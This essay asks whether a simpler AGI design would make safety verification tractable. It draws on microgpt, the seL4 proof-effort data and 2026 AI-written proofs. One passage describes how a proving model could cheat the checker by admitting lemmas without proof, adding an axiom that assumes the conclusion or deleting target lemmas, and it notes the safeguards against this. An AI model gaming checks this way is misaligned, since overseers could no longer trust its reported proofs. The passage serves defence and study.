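# Would a simpler AGI design make safety verification tractable?

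## The claim that a simpler design would be easier to check

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, disagree about whether anyone could establish beforehand that an AGI is safe. Some think people could check an AGI built on a few well-understood principles, much as engineers check a flight-control program, but could not check one that was sprawling or opaque. Companies currently build AI by a method that produces opaque systems, so anyone who accepts this claim has a reason to look for another method, while those who reject it have a reason to spend the effort elsewhere.

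In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and an early writer on AI risk, put the claim in negative form on Twitter. He complained that humans have poor prospects of securing AI systems that consist of billions of inscrutable floating-point numbers (a computer's version of decimals) in large matrices. "Secure" in that exchange meant secure against jailbreaks, the prompts that get a chatbot to break its own rules. He was criticizing models like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which has 175 billion of these numbers.

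The tweet did not describe the better alternative. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, quoted it three years later and said it confused him. One commenter on his post guessed that the alternative was a system with a known procedure for forming beliefs, another for choosing actions, and an explicit function for grading outcomes, all clear enough that people could prove theorems about the whole. Another recalled MIRI's plan from the mid-2000s, when it was still the Singularity Institute. A small team would work out the mathematics of self-improving minds, write the goals into the program by hand, and prove that the program kept those goals each time it rewrote itself. The proof about its goals would hold even if the final system was unreadable. 1a3orn (2023), in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, noted that Yudkowsky and others had suggested in several places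 that the field should seek a more interpretable kind of system, and argued that a better one is probably not possible.

Much of the idea's appeal comes from secure software. A commenter who defended Yudkowsky offered the rule of thumb that securing an arbitrary complex artifact after it is built is far harder than restricting the methods of construction from the start. Byrnes accepted this for ordinary programs. A programmer can easily write a program without a backdoor, a hidden way in for an attacker, but she can hardly rule one out in a compiled program she downloads. Similarly, it is easy to write a program that will certainly stop running, but for some programs nobody can even guess whether they will stop.

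### A GPT in 200 lines

How far this experience applies to AI depends on which part of an AI system people write. *microgpt*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, presents a complete GPT in a single file of 200 lines of Python. A GPT, the kind of language model behind ChatGPT, takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every symbol that could come next.

The 200 lines are the source code, which one person wrote and another can read. They set up a neural network, a long arithmetical formula with adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. microgpt has 4,192 of them. They start out random, so the program's first output is gibberish.

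Training changes the weights. The program has a list of about 32,000 first names. At each step it takes one, say "emma", and the network predicts each letter from the letters before it. The penalty for each prediction, called the loss, is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the letter that came next. The program then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and adjusts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Random guessing among 27 symbols (26 letters and a marker for the start or end of a name) gives a loss of log 27, about 3.3. After 1,000 steps, which take about a minute on a laptop, the loss is near 2.37 and the program generates new names like "kamon" and "karai".

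Names rarely have three consonants in a row. The trained weights reflect this pattern, but nobody wrote it into the source code, so studying the code would not reveal it.

### Facts that people write and facts that systems learn

Byrnes asks whether the programmer of a readable AGI would write facts such as "tires are usually black" into the source code or have the system learn them. If the programmer writes them, the code grows until nobody can follow it, since there are many types of tire, some are not black, and black ones stop looking black when muddy. If the system learns them, the code only defines a learning algorithm. That algorithm may well be short and clear, but GPT-3's was too, and this didn't make what GPT-3 learned readable.

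Doug Lenat's Cyc project spent decades entering common-sense knowledge by hand, and Byrnes treats it as a warning. He also considers whether a different format for learned knowledge would help. If an enormous graph of causes and effects replaced the matrices, people would have to interpret entries such as "Node 484280985 connects to Node 687664334 with weight 0.034". He does not expect much from using fewer numbers either. People might cope with 175,000 of them, but the average adult knows 20,000 words, and he sees no chance that knowledge of the world would fit in 175,000 numbers.

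Johannes Mayer is an alignment researcher who has led a project at AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers to the field. He accepts that the system must learn, but he objects to using gradient descent, the procedure of small adjustments that trains microgpt and larger models like it, to "grow" an intelligence whose workings nobody chose. He would design the algorithms of intelligence directly. They would stay fixed while the system ran, and only its model of the world would change, which should make the system easier to reason about. He would then give it one narrow but decisive task, such as uploading a human mind.

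When Byrnes asked him the tire question, Mayer granted that the world model would contain many unlabeled numbers. He hoped that if people understood the program that builds the model well enough, they could constrain it so that every model it built had certain useful properties, much as banning the "goto" command (which lets a program jump to any other line) helps keep code easy to follow. He did not yet know which properties would prevent danger.

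Byrnes was unconvinced. He compared an image classifier with 100 million weights to one that consists of 5 million lines of Python and a million nonsense variable names. He granted that the Python is easier to read, but not by a huge margin. He also pointed out that machine learning already has the division Mayer wants. People write and understand the procedures that update and consult the store of information, and only the store's contents are obscure.

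Both men expect a large body of learned knowledge that nobody can read entry by entry, but they disagree about whether understanding the program that produces it gives people any real control over what it contains. A more modest hope is that people could read the system's goals even if its world model stays opaque. That requires a design that stores the goals apart from everything else.

### Tests, proofs and specifications

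"Safe" is too vague to check. A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do or must never do. Testing means running the system on a sample of inputs and comparing the results with the specification. Verification means showing that the system meets the specification for every input the specification covers.

Suppose the specification for microgpt is that it never prints a name longer than 16 letters. A tester could generate a thousand names and measure them. To prove the limit, someone would read the code that generates names. It is a loop that makes at most 16 passes, and each pass adds at most one letter, so after k passes the name has at most k letters. This is an invariant, a condition that stays true throughout every run of a program, and the 16-letter limit follows from it. The proof does not depend on the weights, so it holds for a trained network, an untrained one,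 or one whose weights an enemy has rewritten.

Suppose the program must never print a particular obscene word. The source code also shows that it can't meet this requirement, because the last step of the network turns scores into probabilities with a function that gives every symbol more than zero (leaving rounding aside). The program can therefore print any string of up to 16 letters, however it is trained. A realistic specification would cap the probability, say at less than one in a billion per run. Whether microgpt stays under the cap depends on its 4,192 weights. For a single word, anyone can check this by running the network letter by letter and multiplying the probabilities. A ban on offensive names in general is much harder to check, because somebody must first define "offensive" for every string the program could print, and there are 26¹⁶, or about 4 × 10²², strings of exactly 16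 letters.

For larger programs, people write such arguments in a proof assistant, software such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean that checks every step, instead of relying on checking them by eye. An ambitious project tries to prove functional correctness, which means that the program does exactly what its full specification requires. Even then, the guarantee holds only if certain parts of the system, called the trusted base, are correct. For the 16-letter limit, the trusted base includes the Python interpreter and the processor.

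### Four meanings of "simple"

People who call an AGI design simple may be referring to any of four measures of its size. The most obvious is the length of the human-written source code. Mayer wants a compact design, meaning one whose source code is short and rests on a few well-understood principles.

The trained network has a size of its own, usually measured by counting its weights. That count can mislead, since a million identical weights would be easy to describe. Description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, accounts for this by measuring the length of the shortest program that produces the object. For microgpt it can be no greater than the combined length of the 200 lines of code, the list of names and the random starting values, because anyone who has those can repeat the training and get the same weights. Most of that total is the list of names. A short program can therefore produce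 a complicated network, because the complexity comes from the data. Shane Legg proved in 2006 that a program able to learn complex sequences must be about that complex itself, and Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, doubts that starting from a short algorithm makes a system any safer once it has learned.

"Simple" can also mean having few parts. A module is a part of a system that people can understand separately, and an interface is the agreed way two modules interact. Some researchers would build AGI from many separately built modules that exchange information. Each module in such a design might be easy to understand, but there might be thousands of interfaces between them.

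The last size to consider, and the easiest to overlook, is the length of the specification. The 16-letter limit takes one line. "Never manipulate the user" is just as short in English, but a proof needs a precise version that distinguishes manipulating a person from advising one. Byrnes told Mayer that no choice of format for the world model would supply that distinction. If Byrnes is right, every other part of a design could shrink without making the specification any shorter.

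### Short source, enormous network

GPTs show how far apart the length of the source and the number of weights can be. The weight count can be worked out from microgpt's source. The network is a stack of layers. Each layer has four matrices of d × d weights for attention, the step that brings in information from earlier letters, and two matrices of 4d × d for the computation that follows. That makes 12d² per layer, where d is the width of the network. With L layers, V symbols and a maximum length of T, the total is

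12Ld² + (2V + T)d.

Karpathy's file sets L = 1, d = 16, V = 27 and T = 16, which gives 3,072 + 1,120 = 4,192 weights. Changing two of those settings, to 100 layers and a width of 10,000 (roughly the minimum Karpathy gives for production models), would increase that to 120 billion weights, but the file would still have 200 lines. It would be hopelessly slow, because it handles one number at a time in plain Python. But in his view everything the file leaves out is "just efficiency", and none of the changes that turn it into a production system alter the core algorithm.

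Programs that train useful models are longer, though still short by the standards of commercial software. *nanoGPT*, an earlier program of Karpathy's, has about 300 lines for the model and 300 for the training loop. It reproduces the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, in about four days on a machine with eight data-centre graphics processors. The program is short partly because it uses PyTorch, a large software library that is not included in the line count but is still part of the trusted base. Karpathy's later project, *nanochat*, covers training, running the model and a chat window in around 8,000 lines (Willison, 2025).

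In November 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its flagship model, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, about 670 million times as many as microgpt has. A person who read one weight per second without stopping would finish in about 89,000 years. Moonshot's source code is certainly longer than Karpathy's, but even if it ran to a million lines, there would be 2.8 million weights for each line.

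The model may not use all these weights at once. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, has the same total, and Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* puts its active parameters at 104 billion. The network routes each token (a word or piece of a word) to only 16 of 896 specialised blocks. This reduces the computation needed for each token but does little to make a proof easier, because verification has to cover every input, and so every block that some input might reach.

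A GPT is therefore already close to a compact design. Its source is short, and people understand the training procedure line by line, but they cannot read the trained model. Anyone who expects compactness to bring safety has to name something a better compact design would have that a GPT lacks. The candidates so far are learned knowledge in a form that people can constrain, goals stored separately where people can read them, and a proof that the goals survive learning.

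### The minimality principle

Yudkowsky has also argued for a "principle of minimality", which concerns the danger of an AGI's plan rather than the length of its program. *Minimality principle* (2017) starts from the premise that, with the first AGI, slightly more power means slightly more danger. That system should therefore carry out the least dangerous plan that prevents later AGIs from destroying the world. Yudkowsky measures a plan's danger by the thinking it requires of the AGI, so a plan with few risky-looking physical actions may still count as dangerous.

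The same rule applies inside the system. Yudkowsky's example is an AGI that searches every possible domain for strategies to reach a goal. He considers such searches dangerous but sometimes necessary. A design that follows the rule would keep routine searches within one domain and make wider ones rare and visible to the programmers. The system would need permission before each wider search and validation of the results before continuing.

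The minimality principle does not limit the length of the source code. Permission checks and barriers between domains add code, so a design could get longer as it satisfies the principle better. A 200-line program that searched every domain on every query would violate it completely. Evidence about code size therefore has little bearing on the principle, and the principle does not support the claim about compact designs.

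### What would settle the claim

Part of the claim can be checked against records of ordinary software. If shorter programs are easier to verify, past proofs should have taken more effort for longer code, and it matters a great deal whether the effort grew in proportion to length or faster. The length of the specification might predict the effort better than the length of the code. AI systems now write proofs too, which could reduce the work of verification without widening what a proof covers. Defect density, the number of known defects per thousand lines of code, is also relevant. If it stays level as programs grow, a small program has fewer defects only because it has fewer lines. For designs with many parts, it also matters whether dividing a system into modules saves more work than the new interfaces create, and whether a small verified part can protect people from a large unverified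 one.

The rest concerns learned weights, where the record of software verification may be a poor guide. Even a short program that has learned nothing can be hard to predict. People have proved properties of trained networks, but those networks may be far smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro and the properties far weaker than safety. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a network's behaviour by the computations its weights carry out, might find parts of a trained network that people could check one at a time, or they might find that no such parts exist. Somebody would still have to write the specification, which means deciding which precise statement about an AGI, once proved, would justify calling it aligned.

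## How the effort of proof grows with code and specification

There is an unusually detailed record of the effort that went into fully proving seL4, an operating-system kernel that researchers in Sydney designed and then proved correct. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with complete control of the hardware, so a single bug in it can do any amount of damage. seL4 is a microkernel, which means its designers moved as much as they could, including the device drivers, out of the kernel and into ordinary programs. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code when the team first completed the proof in 2009, according to *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group that maintains seL4. The proof covers 7,500 of the C lines.

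A kernel this short can still be complex. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) report in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that radically reducing the kernel's size made the remaining parts depend heavily on one another. This interdependence considerably affected how much effort the proof took.

### Four descriptions of one kernel

The proof links four descriptions of the same kernel. The abstract specification sets out what each request to the kernel should achieve, but not how. The executable specification adds the algorithms and data structures. Programmers wrote the C code by hand for speed, and the binary is the machine instructions that the processor runs.

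The scheduler decides which thread (a sequence of instructions that a program is running) gets the processor next. The original abstract specification let it choose any thread that was ready to run. The executable specification had to define the rule for choosing and the queues in which threads wait. The C code had to store those queues in memory as records that point to one another.

A refinement proof between each description and the next shows that the more detailed one can do only what the less detailed one permits. For example, if the C scheduler always picks a thread by priority, and that thread is always ready to run, the abstract specification allows its choice. Since each link in the chain has such a proof, the binary can do nothing that the abstract specification forbids. This property, called functional correctness, does not show that the abstract specification describes the kernel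 people wanted.

The team built the first two refinement proofs by hand in the proof assistant Isabelle. Automatic tools did most of the third, from C to binary, so the guarantee no longer depends on the compiler. It still depends on the hardware, the boot code, the hand-written assembly and the operations that manage the processor's caches.

Klein and colleagues estimate that invariants took 80% of the effort in the first refinement proof. Suppose the kernel keeps its waiting threads in a doubly linked list, in which each entry points to the one before it and the one after it. The proof depends on these pointers always matching. Because a stray pointer anywhere in the kernel could corrupt the list, somebody has to show that every function leaves it intact, including functions that aren't meant to edit it. When the team later redesigned the scheduler to respond faster in the worst case, the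 change led to a new invariant for the whole kernel, that every thread in the ready queue can run. Proving this invariant and the new code took nine person-months.

The designers had already designed the kernel to reduce this work. It handles most requests in two phases. The first does all the checks without changing anything, and the second cannot fail, so the kernel never has to undo a half-finished operation. The kernel ignores interrupts except at a few chosen points. The verified version also runs on only one processor, because proofs about parallel code are much harder.

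### What the proof cost

Published figures for the effort of verifying seL4 differ because they cover different work. Klein and colleagues (2014) put the whole correctness proof at 20.5 person-years. About 9 of these went on tools and libraries, many of them reusable, and half a person-year went on the two specifications. The first refinement proof took 8 person-years and the second took 3. Heiser, a co-author of the 2014 paper, counts only these two proofs in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), which gives 11 person-years for seL4 itself. Trustworthy Systems gives a total of 25 person-years, but that includes designing, documenting and programming the kernel.

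The reported number of lines varies too. The usual figure is 200,000 lines of Isabelle, but Heiser objects that this includes software-generated proofs and that people wrote 165,000. The group's statistics page describes all 200,000 as manually written, but Heiser's figure is based on the more detailed count in the original paper. The total had grown to over 600,000 lines by 2017 because the group went on to prove security properties and to support new features and hardware.

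The figures of 11 person-years and 165,000 lines are better for judging how effort grows, since a team that verifies a second kernel need not build all the tools again. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, so proving it took five times as much work. The team expected to need about 6 person-years to verify another kernel of this kind. Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and the verification found another 144.

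### Three correlations

The researchers divided seL4 into pieces and compared them to see how proof effort grows, because a single total for one kernel cannot show this. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) brings together three of these comparisons.

For each request that a program can make of the kernel, the researchers compared the number of lines of specification with the number of lines of C that deal with it. The two rose together roughly in a straight line, with a correlation of 0.92 between the abstract specification and the C code (1 would be perfect). The researchers also scored each request from its description in the seL4 user manual, using an industrial method that estimates the size of software from what it does for users. These scores had a correlation of only 0.19 with the length of the code. As with "never manipulate the user", the description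 in ordinary language gave little idea of the detail behind it.

Klein and colleagues (2017) accept that the straight line might look worrying, because large programs will have large specifications, which are hard to trust. They propose proving short, general properties of the specification. For example, seL4's integrity theorem states that no program can change data without authorisation. Proving it took 7.4 person-months, which the team estimated was about a tenth of the effort needed to prove it directly on the C code. It took so little effort only because the functional-correctness proof already existed and extended the result to the code. The total effort of proving a short safety property therefore includes the work of connecting it to the running system.

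Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014) compared proof length with effort in nine projects connected with seL4 and found that person-weeks rose linearly with lines of proof. Proof length accounted for 91% of the variation in effort (R² = 0.914). The relationship was also linear for individual contributions, but with a clearly different slope. Lines of proof are therefore a usable stand-in for effort within one team.

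The remaining comparison, between the size of a statement and the length of its proof, matters most for large systems. In *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) measured 15,018 lemmas, the smaller theorems that make up a large proof, with about 215,000 lines of proof. Four of the six collections belonged to seL4. The other two were proofs about a Java-like programming language and about SAT solvers, programs that look for ways to make a logical formula true. In each collection, proof length grew with the square of statement size, so a statement twice as large needed roughly four times as much proof.

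The three results suggest that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. Matichuk (2018), in *Automation for Proof Engineering*, gives an informal reason. If n properties must hold over k lines of code, the proof needs about n × k lines. Ten invariants over 1,000 lines make 10,000 combinations to check. A program twice as long is likely to have about twice as many invariants, and twenty invariants over 2,000 lines make 40,000 combinations.

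### What counts as the size of a statement

The quadratic result depends on an unusual way of measuring a statement's size. Matichuk and colleagues counted the distinct definitions a statement relies on, directly or indirectly, so a lemma that mentions the kernel's abstract specification counts as large even if its text is short. They measured a proof's length by adding up the lines for the lemma and for every lemma it depends on, counting each one once.

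This raw measure is flawed because it counts definitions that the proof never uses, as Matichuk shows with a toy example. Suppose that understanding a proposition C takes about 300 definitions. The statement "C is false or C is true" then has a raw size of about 300, but its proof takes one step because the statement holds whatever C means. The idealised size leaves out the unused definitions and counts only "not" and "or", so it is 2.

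In seL4's confidentiality proof, this correction from raw to idealised sizes raised the share of variation that a quadratic curve accounted for from 15% to 73%. A cluster of lemmas mentioned the entire abstract specification but stated something general that did not depend on it. These lemmas had raw sizes of around 2,000 and almost no proof. Matichuk's thesis gives figures for all six collections, along with the size of each one's main theorem.

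| Collection | R² with raw size | R² with idealised size | Idealised size of main theorem | Lines to prove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4: invariants | 0.845 | 0.937 | 949 | 32,214 |
| seL4: first refinement | 0.724 | 0.799 | 1,746 | 67,856 |
| seL4: integrity | 0.735 | 0.889 | 1,083 | 8,116 |
| seL4: confidentiality | 0.154 | 0.730 | 1,323 | 19,579 |
| Java-like language | 0.457 | 0.694 | 453 | 39,821 |
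| SAT solvers | 0.798 | 0.802 | 57 | 21,788 |

Idealised size fits finished proofs better, but it cannot be used to forecast new ones, because nobody can be sure which definitions a proof will use until it is finished. Klein and colleagues (2017) argue that an engineer who knew the system could exclude the obviously irrelevant definitions beforehand. This is plausible, but they do not test it.

The last two columns of the table show a more serious limit. No single curve would fit all six main theorems. The main theorem about SAT solvers has an idealised size of 57 and took 21,788 lines to prove. seL4's integrity theorem is 19 times as large but took 8,116 lines, partly because its proof could use invariants from an earlier one. The quadratic relationship appears within each project, but its multiplier ranges from 0.006 for the integrity proof to 4.12 for the SAT solvers, a nearly 700-fold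 difference, so someone starting a new project would not know which multiplier to use.

### The check on a public archive

Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues (2015), in *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*, ran the same analysis on a public library of Isabelle proofs. The library then held 215 articles, each a separate proof project, with 64,497 lemmas in total. The quadratic curve fitted 50 articles well (R² above 0.7) and another 50 less well (R² between 0.5 and 0.7). In the remaining articles, about half the total, the fit was worse or there were too few lemmas to judge.

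The best fits came mainly from software verification, so the pattern is not unique to seL4. But it does not extend to formal proof in general, and even among the articles that fit well, the multipliers varied from 0.07 to 21.29. Blanchette and colleagues concluded that statement size alone cannot predict the length of a proof.

One of the poor fits is an article called *Psi_Calculi*, which describes a formal language. Nearly every lemma in it mentions the definition of that language, which is so large that most of the statements come out at almost the same size. Some of their proofs are long and others are short, so we can't distinguish them by counting definitions.

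### Why proof-to-code ratios mislead

People often compare verified systems by a simpler figure, the number of lines of proof per line of code. Heiser considers this figure meaningless and explains why using the example of a function that sorts a list of whole numbers.

A first specification for a sorting function might require the output to be a list of whole numbers in ascending order, as long as the input. A function that ignores the numbers in its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on, up to the right length, would meet these conditions. Requiring every number in the output to occur in the input would rule this function out, but a faulty function could still turn [1, 0, 1] into [0, 0, 1]. The specification must therefore also require each number to occur equally often in both lists.

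A correct sorting function has the same code under all three specifications, but the proof gets longer each time. A team that proves less will therefore report fewer lines of proof per line of code and look more efficient. Code length can also overstate the effort of proof. Matichuk imagines a program with 100,000 lines of extremely complex code whose main function returns immediately without calling any of it. The proof would be trivial, even though the program would look hard to verify by any measure of size.

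Heiser was responding to a peer-reviewed paper whose table of proof-to-code ratios seemed to show large efficiency gains since seL4. He added the sizes missing from the table. CertiKOS is another kernel, SeKVM is a hypervisor (software that lets several operating systems share a machine), and Ironclad is a set of secure applications and the system software they need. Sizes are in thousands of lines.

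| System | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof per line of code | Proof per line of specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 34 |
| CertiKOS | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 68 |
| SeKVM | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 14 |
| Ironclad | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 9.5 |

seL4 has the longest specification by some distance, which helps to explain why it needed the most proof. Ironclad is hard to compare with the rest because its team relied on automatic solvers, while people guided the other three proofs step by step. Heiser also warns against the ratios in the last column. Comparing ratios makes sense only if the two quantities grow in proportion, and he believes that proof grows with the square of specification.

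Heiser's own figures allow a rough test of that belief. If he is right, dividing proof length by the square of specification length should give similar results for the three hand-guided proofs. With lengths in thousands of lines, the result is 6.9 for seL4, 8.3 for SeKVM and 48 for CertiKOS. Dividing by the square of code length instead gives 2.3, 1.7 and 2.2, a much better match. Heiser dismisses that match because code length doesn't measure how much a team has proved, and the sorting example is a good reason to agree with him. But three systems from three teams are too few to confirm a quadratic law for whole systems, or to show whether proof length depends on the size of the code or of the specification.

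### A specification ten times as large

seL4 has around 10,000 lines of code, and by 2018 its proofs totaled more than 500,000 lines. Matichuk extrapolates that if proof size grows quadratically, a program of 100,000 lines would probably need tens of millions of lines of proof.

The same calculation for functional correctness alone starts from 165,000 lines and 11 person-years. Suppose the specification grew tenfold, from 4,900 lines to 49,000. In the middle row below, only the work on invariants is assumed to grow with the square of the specification's size. That work took about 6.4 of the 11 person-years (80% of the first refinement proof), and the other 4.6 would grow in proportion. The costs use a rate of about $139,000 per person-year, derived from Klein and colleagues' (2014) figures for the whole project.

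| How effort grows | Person-years | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the specification | 110 | $15 million |
| Invariants with the square, the rest in proportion | 686 | $95 million |
| With the square of the specification | 1,100 | $153 million |

In lines of proof, proportional growth would mean 1.65 million and quadratic growth 16.5 million. A team of a hundred would finish in just over a year in the first case and in eleven years in the last. A rich company could pay for either. With a specification a hundred times as large, however, the two figures become 1,100 and 110,000 person-years, and no project could find enough people for the second. (All this assumes that people write the proofs, which is no longer a safe assumption now that AI systems write them too.)

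Cutting a specification to a tenth of its length would save 90% of the proof effort if effort grows in proportion to length, and 99% if it grows with the square of length. This is the best support in the seL4 record for the idea that simpler designs are easier to check. But the saving depends on shortening the specification, so a shorter program that has to meet the same requirements, such as a shorter sorting algorithm, might save much less.

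There are good reasons to doubt the quadratic figures. The researchers measured lemmas inside finished projects and did not compare whole systems of different sizes. The 15,018 lemmas are also not independent, because the total for a large lemma includes the totals for the smaller lemmas it depends on. The chain of correlations is also incomplete. One study measured specifications in lines and another measured statements in definitions, and Klein and colleagues (2017) acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that the two measures correlate.

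seL4's own history provides a small test on a whole system. Between the first version and the final one, the team changed about 12% of the prototype's code and added another 37%. If effort grew with the square of the code, a kernel 1.37 times as long should have needed 1.88 times as much work, or 88% more. Klein and colleagues (2014) report that updating the proof took about 32% of the time they had already spent on verification. This is slightly less than even proportional growth would predict. The team had gained experience by then, so the comparison probably understates the true growth, but it shows no sign of a square.

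Another change affected less than 5% of the code, but the team had to rework 17% of the proof. A new request that combined a few existing ones in a fixed sequence took only about a week to verify. In both cases, the effort depended on how much of the existing kernel relied on what changed, and the amount of new code was a poor guide to it.

This fits Matichuk's guess that the quadratic pattern will hold most consistently for invariants over code that does not divide into modules. seL4 is an extreme case of such code. Heiser argues that splitting a system into modules could make it take much less effort to verify, but he doubts that anyone could split seL4.

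Design can also reduce the multiplier. The seL4 group created Cogent, a programming language that leaves out features that make proofs difficult, such as built-in loops and shared references to changeable memory. Its compiler translates each program into C and automatically proves that the translation is correct. Klein and colleagues (2017) used Cogent to write a file system and verified two of its main operations. This took about 0.69 person-months per 100 lines, compared with 1.65 for seL4. Since the proof was incomplete, they claim only that Cogent reduces the effort by a third to a half. The file systems they wrote in Cogent generally ran 10–20% slower than versions in ordinary C.

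Cogent is fairly direct evidence that restricting how people build software makes it easier to verify, as defenders of simpler AGI designs suppose. How much this helps with larger systems depends on how fast effort grows with the length of the specification. Halving the multiplier lets a team verify a specification twice as long with the same effort if effort is proportional to length, but only 41% longer if effort grows with the square of length.

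## What changes when AI systems write the proofs

In 2026 language models took over much of the work of writing proofs. One project that year produced about 180 million lines of proof, roughly a thousand times as many as people wrote to prove seL4 functionally correct.

### A model proposes and a checker decides

An AI system can write a proof, submit it to a proof assistant, and revise it until the proof assistant accepts it. For example, microgpt's 16-letter limit relies on the invariant that a name has at most k letters after k passes. The AI system might write a proof that covers the step from k to k + 1 but omits the case k = 0. The proof assistant would reject this proof and display the remaining goal, which is to show that a name has no letters after zero passes. The AI system would then add the missing case and resubmit the whole proof.

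Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, built a system called Aria around this loop. They give the name of a lemma to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose programming agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7. The agent looks up the statement and the earlier lemmas in the source file and writes a complete proof. Rocq's kernel, the core program that checks each step, then accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the agent receives the failing step, the error message and the open goal, and it may try up to 30 times. Aria lets the agent choose its own method, whereas earlier systems made the model follow a fixed procedure, such as predicting one step at a time.

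*Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that writing safety proofs is one of the best uses for language models, even though they often produce confident nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program, so people can examine it far more thoroughly than they could examine the model. Kan and colleagues say that "trust is free", meaning that a model may fail to find a proof, but people can believe any proof the checker accepts. This holds even if the model is trying to deceive its users, unless it finds a bug in the checker.

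A model can still cheat by getting the kernel to accept something other than the intended theorem. Rocq's Admitted command, for example, accepts a lemma without a proof. The model could also add an axiom that assumes the conclusion, or delete the lemma. Aria blocks edits that introduce such shortcuts, and after each turn it checks that every target lemma is still present and unaltered. The trusted base therefore includes these checks as well as the kernel.

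### From half the theorems to all of them

In February 2026, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* that their AI system, AutoReal-Prover, proved 51.67% of 660 seL4 theorems. The best earlier result on seL4 was 27.06%, which GPT-4 achieved on a different set of 340 theorems. They built AutoReal-Prover by training a small open model with 7 billion weights on about 200,000 seL4 proof steps with explanations, leaving out steps from the test theorems. It also proved 53.88% of 451 theorems from three security projects in the public archive of Isabelle proofs.

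Aria followed in July. Its main test was Iris, a framework for proving facts about programs in which several threads change the same memory. These proofs must cover every order in which the threads might act, and a single lemma can take an expert days. Aria proved all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's four core modules without human help. It also proved 217 lemmas about the standard libraries of the programming language Rust and all 318 lemmas in reglang, a library about formal languages. Earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight of the reglang lemmas.

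| System | Proofs attempted | Number | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | seL4 | 340 | 27% |
| Rango (2025) | Open-source Rocq projects | 10,396 | 32% |
| AutoReal-Prover (February 2026) | seL4 | 660 | 52% |
| Aria (July 2026) | Iris core | 4,257 | 100% |

The table probably exaggerates the pace. AutoReal-Prover is small enough to run on a company's own machines and writes each proof in one go without consulting Isabelle, while Aria uses a leading commercial model and gets 30 attempts with feedback. Iris has also been public since 2015, so Claude may have seen many of the original proofs in training. Kan and colleagues included 72 lemmas that nobody had yet ported to an unfinished Lean version of Iris. Aria proved all 72, but Rocq proofs of them already existed.

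In all these tests, experts had already divided the work into lemmas, so the tests did not measure whether an AI system could work out which lemmas to prove. This matters because much of the effort in seL4 went into discovering which invariants the kernel needed.

### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

Two larger projects started from ordinary software that had no such list. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with Theorem, a formal-verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All of them belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes programs, which means running them on vast numbers of generated inputs to see whether any cause a crash.

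Fuzzing requires a small test program that accepts any string of bytes and passes it to the library. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project converted these existing tests into formal specifications automatically. Each specification has the same form:

for every input x smaller than 64 MB, the program run on x exits normally.

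There are about 256^64,000,000 such inputs, a number with about 154 million digits, so fuzzing could never cover them all. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that a normal exit rules out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions (checks that programmers write into their code). The 123 libraries have 239 of these test programs, and the guarantee covers only the code that the programs reach.

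Like seL4's, these proofs don't depend on the compiler, but they do depend on a mathematical model of the processor and of how Linux runs a program. The processor is a RISC-V, whose instruction set is easier to model than the x86 set that most desktop computers use. The proofs don't cover the same library compiled for x86, because its instructions are different. A week after Anthropic's post, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented what the two companies believe is the first published proof that covers a whole x86 Linux program. They made it with frontier models and expert guidance.

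"Exits normally" is a weak requirement. An image library that ignored its input and stopped at once would satisfy it. Its advantage is that it applies unchanged to every program, so nobody has to write a new specification for each library. Claude also proved a much stronger result, that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, which compresses data, conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for its format. The content of that specification also existed already, because engineers had agreed on it decades earlier.

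Trying to prove programs correct also turned up bugs. If a program can crash, a theorem saying it cannot is false, and the step where the proof gets stuck often helps identify the input that causes the crash. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow (writing past the end of a block of memory) in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

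### Adding up the lines

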